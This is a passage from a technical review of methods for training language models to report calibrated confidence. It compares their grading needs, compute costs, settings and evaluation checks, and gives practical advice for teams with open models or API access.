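They also question the value of a supervised start, reporting that RLCR did as well or better without the one Damani and colleagues used for mathematics. Their figures are more mixed. With that start, RLCR's average error rate was lower on mathematics (0.163 against 0.193) but higher on other subjects (0.420 against 0.387). The 500 examples in that supervised start taught the model to write critiques of solutions, whereas CalibSFT teaches it to spread its confidence over the scale. CalibSFT changes the starting point and CARE changes the reward, so a developer could use both, though neither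 paper tests the combination.

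## What these methods demand in practice and how to choose

Researchers mean different things when they call trained confidence complicated. Jang and colleagues apply the word to reinforcement learning and probes in general. Li and colleagues object to sampling each question many times, which takes compute and adds noise, and to labels from a second model, which may be biased. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni and colleagues criticise estimators outside the language model because the model never learns to express its confidence. Kapoor and colleagues list as a drawback that their own design needs one set of weights for answering and another for judging. Most of these complaints come from papers that propose an alternative, so it helps to compare them with measurements of what each method requires.

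### Grading the answers

Any method that learns how often a model is right needs graded answers. A program can grade mathematics and many short factual answers with very little effort. For the more loosely worded answers in TriviaQA, Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B compare each answer with the reference, so the grader need not be larger than the model being trained. Questions without reference answers need human graders, and Kapoor and colleagues note that labels can be expensive where experts are rare. An expert who takes two minutes per answer would need about 33 hours to grade 1,000 answers.

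An automatic grader's mistakes can also distort the confidence that a model learns. Suppose the grader rejects a share $a$ of the right answers and accepts a share $b$ of the wrong ones. Among answers with a true chance $p$ of being right, it accepts a share

$$p' = (1-a)\,p + b\,(1-p)$$

A well-trained model learns to state $p'$ instead of $p$. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.05$, it states 81.5% for answers that are right 90% of the time, and 22% for answers that are right 20% of the time. A test that uses the same grader would still show perfect calibration. A few hundred hand-graded answers can reveal the error, and rescaling the model's stated confidence to fit them can correct much of it.

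The amount of grading depends on the method. Kapoor and colleagues' judge gets most of its benefit from 1,000 graded answers, and ConfTuner used 2,000. Reinforcement learning needs far more, because new answers must be graded throughout training. In Wang and colleagues' runs, each of 160 updates used eight answers to each of 64 questions, or about 82,000 graded answers in all. For most methods, the program also graded and discarded many more answers, from questions where the model's answers were all right or all wrong. People could not realistically grade that many. Rewarding Doubt could be an exception. It trains only the confidence, so a developer could in principle have people grade a fixed set of answers once and reuse it.

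### Access and extra models

To change what a model says about its own confidence, a developer needs the model's weights, or at least a fine-tuning service like the one Lin and colleagues used for GPT-3. A probe needs only the hidden states, but the developer will have to modify any serving software that returns only text. A separate judge that works from the question and answer needs neither the model's weights nor its hidden states.

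LACIE needs a second model, the listener, to train the speaker, but the speaker runs without it afterward. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ran the two as separate processes, using two GPUs for the 7-billion-parameter models and four for the 70-billion-parameter one. Every ten updates, the listener scores validation replies to help choose which version of the speaker to keep.

Kapoor and colleagues' judge stays in use, but it takes little extra memory because it is a LoRA adapter on the same base model. A server can keep one copy of the base weights and switch the adapter on for judging, though each answer still needs an extra pass through the model. Kapoor and colleagues would prefer one model that can both answer and judge, but they warn that the correctness labels would then change as the model learned. RLCR deals with this by grading new answers throughout training, so it needs an automatic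 grader.

The objection that Bani-Harouni and colleagues raise to outside estimators matters most when the confidence has to be part of the reply. If software displays the confidence beside the answer, or uses it to decide which questions to send to a person, an outside estimator works just as well.

### What training costs

Published training times range from a few minutes to a week. They come from different graphics cards, models and datasets, so only large differences are informative. A common unit is the GPU-hour, one graphics card running for one hour.

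*Rewarding Doubt* reports that each run took seven days on one Nvidia A40 card, or 168 GPU-hours. Much of that time is due to the size of the dataset. Each run made two passes over about 174,000 questions, taking about 1.7 seconds per question on each pass. At that rate, two passes over 5,000 questions would take about five hours, though the paper doesn't test whether such a short run would work.

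Kapoor and colleagues report "1-3 GPU days" on four RTX 8000 cards. Taken literally, this is 24 to 72 GPU-hours, but it is 96 to 288 if they mean one to three days on all four cards.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues give no training time for LACIE, but Li and colleagues retrained it on four A40s in 26 minutes, compared with 120 minutes for SaySelf and 4 for their own ConfTuner. These times appear to exclude data preparation. SaySelf's dataset, which Li and colleagues reused, required 9 million sampled answers. LACIE requires 100,000 replies and two further model calls for each. ConfTuner needs only one answer to each of 2,000 questions, so its overall advantage is probably larger than the difference in training times.

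Preparation also accounts for most of the compute that CalibSFT adds. On B20Z cards, Wang and colleagues measured 8.8 GPU-hours for its fine-tuning stage and 127.3 for RLCR. Sampling 50 answers to each question took another 147 GPU-hours, which is not included when they emphasise that fine-tuning takes only 6.9% as many GPU-hours as RLCR. With sampling, CalibSFT followed by RLCR takes about 278 GPU-hours, more than twice as many as RLCR alone. Sampling ten answers per question takes 32 GPU-hours and reduces the total to about 163. A developer can reuse the samples in later experiments with the same model and prompt.

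The next table sets these costs against the results for Qwen3-8B. The ten-answer version is from a smaller experiment that used only 5,400 of the sampled answers and stopped after supervised training:

| Training | GPU-hours | Mathematics: AUROC / Brier | Other tests: AUROC / Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.719 / 0.332 | 0.657 / 0.452 |
| Supervised only, ten answers per question | 41 | 0.797 / 0.177 | 0.678 / 0.308 |
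| RLCR | 127 | 0.824 / 0.144 | 0.694 / 0.311 |
| CalibSFT with 50 answers per question, then RLCR | 278 | 0.863 / 0.128 | 0.713 / 0.232 |

Supervised training achieved about three quarters of RLCR's gain in AUROC on mathematics with a third of the compute, and it matched RLCR's Brier score on the other tests. This is the strongest support for Jang and colleagues' view that simpler training can achieve much of the benefit, but it needs replication. On the other tests, the main version of CalibSFT, used alone, ranked answers worse than the untrained model did, and it is unclear why the smaller version did better.

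RLCR also raised accuracy on mathematics from 59.3% to 65.3%, so part of the training effort goes toward better answers. A team that already runs correctness-only reinforcement learning can add the confidence reward with little extra work, because it already samples answers and has a program to grade them.

### Settings

Reinforcement learning has many settings, such as the form of the reward, the penalty for badly formatted replies, the number of answers per question and the rules for discarding questions. For questions with several correct answers, Bani-Harouni and colleagues multiplied Rewarding Doubt's reward by five to widen its range.

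In supervised training, a poor choice of confidence target can hurt results more than the choice between supervised training and reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same pool of answers with five kinds of confidence target. On mathematics, AUROC was 0.797 with CalibSFT's mixture of success rate and correctness, 0.747 with token probabilities, 0.735 with Jang and colleagues' success rates, 0.711 with another model's grades, and 0.577 with SaySelf's agreement among samples. The test somewhat favours CalibSFT because the pool contained one right and one wrong answer to each question, and a success rate gives both answers the same target. In addition, SaySelf's version used only the right answers.

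Training a linear probe involves the fewest decisions. The developer chooses a layer, a token position and a penalty on large weights, and can test many combinations quickly after storing the hidden states. Jang and colleagues' criticism about complexity therefore applies much more to reinforcement learning than to probes.

### When the model changes

Fine-tuning a model for a new task can disturb its confidence scores. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared 12 scores before and after supervised fine-tuning, using six models on translation, question answering and mathematics. Across the 216 combinations of score, model and task, the scores became worse at ranking outputs by quality in 112 (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 significant). The direction of the change could not be predicted from the original model. One model correctly answered that lightning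 can strike the same place twice, with a score of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it answered that lightning never does, with a score of 0.70.

The comparison may overstate the effect of further training, because the models were not necessarily attempting the task before fine-tuning. Between the first and last passes through the training data, 110 combinations got worse, but only two did so significantly. The study also tested only token probabilities and agreement among samples, not stated confidence or trained probes. Still, fine-tuning changes the hidden states that a probe uses and which questions the model gets right. A developer should therefore retest any confidence score after an update, and collect new graded answers if the score fails the test.

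A judge that works from text can serve several models, as Kapoor and colleagues suggest, so this work need not be repeated in full for each one. If the judge transfers as well as Xiao and colleagues' general judge did, a new model may need only enough graded answers to test the judge and rescale its scores.

### The methods side by side

Every method needs graded answers and a fresh test after each update. Only some need a listener, a separate judge, repeated samples or long training runs, so a developer can avoid these by choosing a different method. In the table, "plus data" means that the published time appears to exclude generating and grading the answers.

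| Method | Graded answers in published runs | Access | Extra model | Training cost | Added cost per answer | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 5,000 to 50,000 | Hidden states | None | One pass per answer and a tiny classifier | Negligible | Number added by software |
| APRICOT | About 12,000 | Text | Small classifier | Fine-tuning a small model | One pass through the small model | Number added by software |
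| Kapoor and colleagues' judge | 1,000 to 20,000 | Weights of an open model | Judge | 1 to 3 GPU-days | One pass through the judge | Number added by software |
| LACIE | 100,000 | Weights | Listener, in training only | 1.7 GPU-hours, plus data | None | Tone and wording |
| Jang and colleagues' fine-tuning | About 7,500 | Weights | None | Short LoRA run, plus data | A few tokens | Stated number |
| ConfTuner | 2,000 | Weights | None | 0.3 GPU-hours, plus data | A few tokens | Stated number |
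| Rewarding Doubt | About 174,000 questions, twice | Weights | None | 168 GPU-hours | A few tokens | Stated number |
| RLCR | At least 82,000 | Weights | None | 127 GPU-hours | A few tokens, or about 140 with a written analysis | Stated number |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 1.8 million, plus RLCR's | Weights | None | 278 GPU-hours | A few tokens | Stated number |

Most of these methods need little compute once trained, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues argue of their own. In Li and colleagues' timings, the trained models answered a test set in one minute, while averaging the confidence from three prompts to an untrained model took ten minutes.

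A model trained to state numbers can also express its confidence in words. Li and colleagues asked a Llama model trained with ConfTuner to describe its uncertainty, and had GPT-4o estimate the percentage that each reply implied. Averaged over five datasets, these estimates ranked answers about as well as stated percentages did (AUROC 0.682 versus 0.674) but were less well calibrated (ECE 0.148 versus 0.108).

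### A team with an open 8B model, 1,000 graded answers and one GPU

Suppose a team uses an 8-billion-parameter model to answer technical questions about industrial equipment. Its engineers have graded 1,000 answers by hand and found 60% correct. A reasonable split is 600 answers for training, 200 for choosing settings and rescaling, and 200 for the final test.

The team should begin with the model's prompted confidence and its token probabilities, which need no training. It can then store the hidden states for all the answers, fit linear probes at several layers, and compare the probes with a small text classifier. If any of these scores is good enough for the intended use, the team does not need to fine-tune the language model.

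If not, Kapoor and colleagues' judge is the best next step, as long as software can display or use the number. It has the best evidence that it works with so few examples. At their reported speed, three passes over 600 answers would take at most an hour or two on one GPU, and the team can use the second group of answers to decide when to stop training.

If the model itself has to state its confidence, ConfTuner suits the data better than Jang and colleagues' method. ConfTuner needs one grade per question, so the team can use all 600 training answers. Jang and colleagues' method needs ten, so 600 grades would cover only 60 questions. The main risk with ConfTuner is that the model keeps stating a few high numbers, as Qwen did in Li and colleagues' tests.

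With an automatic grader, the team could also consider supervised training or RLCR. Supervised training on ten answers per question takes 41 GPU-hours, which would be less than two days on a card like Wang and colleagues'. RLCR would take more than five days, even if the training fitted on one card, so it makes sense mainly if the team also wants more accurate answers.

### A team with only an API

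A team that uses a commercial model through an API has to start by measuring the model's stated confidence. The developers' reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed don't help with this and offer no evidence that training for stated confidence improved the models. If the stated numbers rank answers well but are too high, a few hundred graded answers are enough to rescale them.

If the ranking is poor, the team can train an open model as a judge. Li and colleagues used ConfTuner to train Llama 3.1 8B to judge GPT-4o's answers. Averaged over five datasets, ECE fell from 0.164 with GPT-4o's own stated confidence to 0.097 with the judge, and AUROC rose from 0.595 to 0.628. Most of the gain was in calibration, and rescaling GPT-4o's numbers might have achieved much of it. AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.649 on StrategyQA, but by less than 0.02 on each of the other datasets.

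A stronger judge might do better, since knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than access to the answering model. The team should use the most capable open model it can afford to fine-tune, and compare it with a cheaper text classifier like APRICOT. It could also measure agreement among repeated samples if it can afford the extra API calls.

The team could also reduce its API bill by answering questions with a small open model and sending only doubtful answers to the commercial one. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o revise Llama's 100 to 400 least confident answers. Accuracy after revision was up to 9.3% higher on HotpotQA and up to 5.5% higher on TruthfulQA when they chose these answers with ConfTuner's scores instead of the untrained model's.

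### Checks before use

These checks apply to every method and should use answers held out from training and rescaling. If the training labels came from an automatic grader, people should grade at least some of the test answers.

1. **Accuracy.** Compare the model before and after training on the same questions, and count refusals separately. This comes first because a model can have a perfect ECE by giving wrong answers with zero confidence. Replies without a readable confidence also need counting. Kapoor and colleagues assigned 0.5 to such replies when testing prompted confidence, which can hide a formatting problem.

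2. **ECE.** Small tests exaggerate this error. If a perfectly calibrated model spreads its confidence evenly over ten bins, its ECE will be about 0.07 on 200 answers and 0.03 on 1,000, purely by chance. The direction of the error matters too. On Wang and colleagues' non-mathematical tests, overconfidence accounted for nearly all of RLCR's ECE (0.310 of 0.312). On mathematics, about a third of it was underconfidence. Rescaling can correct either kind, but a single correction may not suit both subjects.

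3. **AUROC.** Compare the trained score with prompted confidence, token probabilities and a text-only classifier on the same answers. With 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.07, so a small lead over a cheaper method may be due to chance. If the score has to choose between answers to the same question, the test should include such pairs.

4. **Spread of values.** Count how often the model states each number. In Wang and colleagues' mathematics tests, C3RL gave the same confidence in 83% of responses, which leaves little room for choosing a threshold. With CalibSFT followed by RLCR, the three most common values together made up only 21%. A wide spread isn't enough by itself, because random numbers would also pass this check.

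5. **An unfamiliar domain.** Repeat the first four checks on questions from a subject or source that was not in the training data, preferably one where the model is less accurate. Average confidence should fall along with accuracy. Across Wang and colleagues' eight mathematics tests, the rank correlation between the two was 0.62 for RLCR and 0.95 with CalibSFT added. Across the eight other tests, it was only 0.55 and 0.62. If confidence stays high while accuracy drops, the team should collect graded answers from the new domain and rescale before showing users the numbers there.
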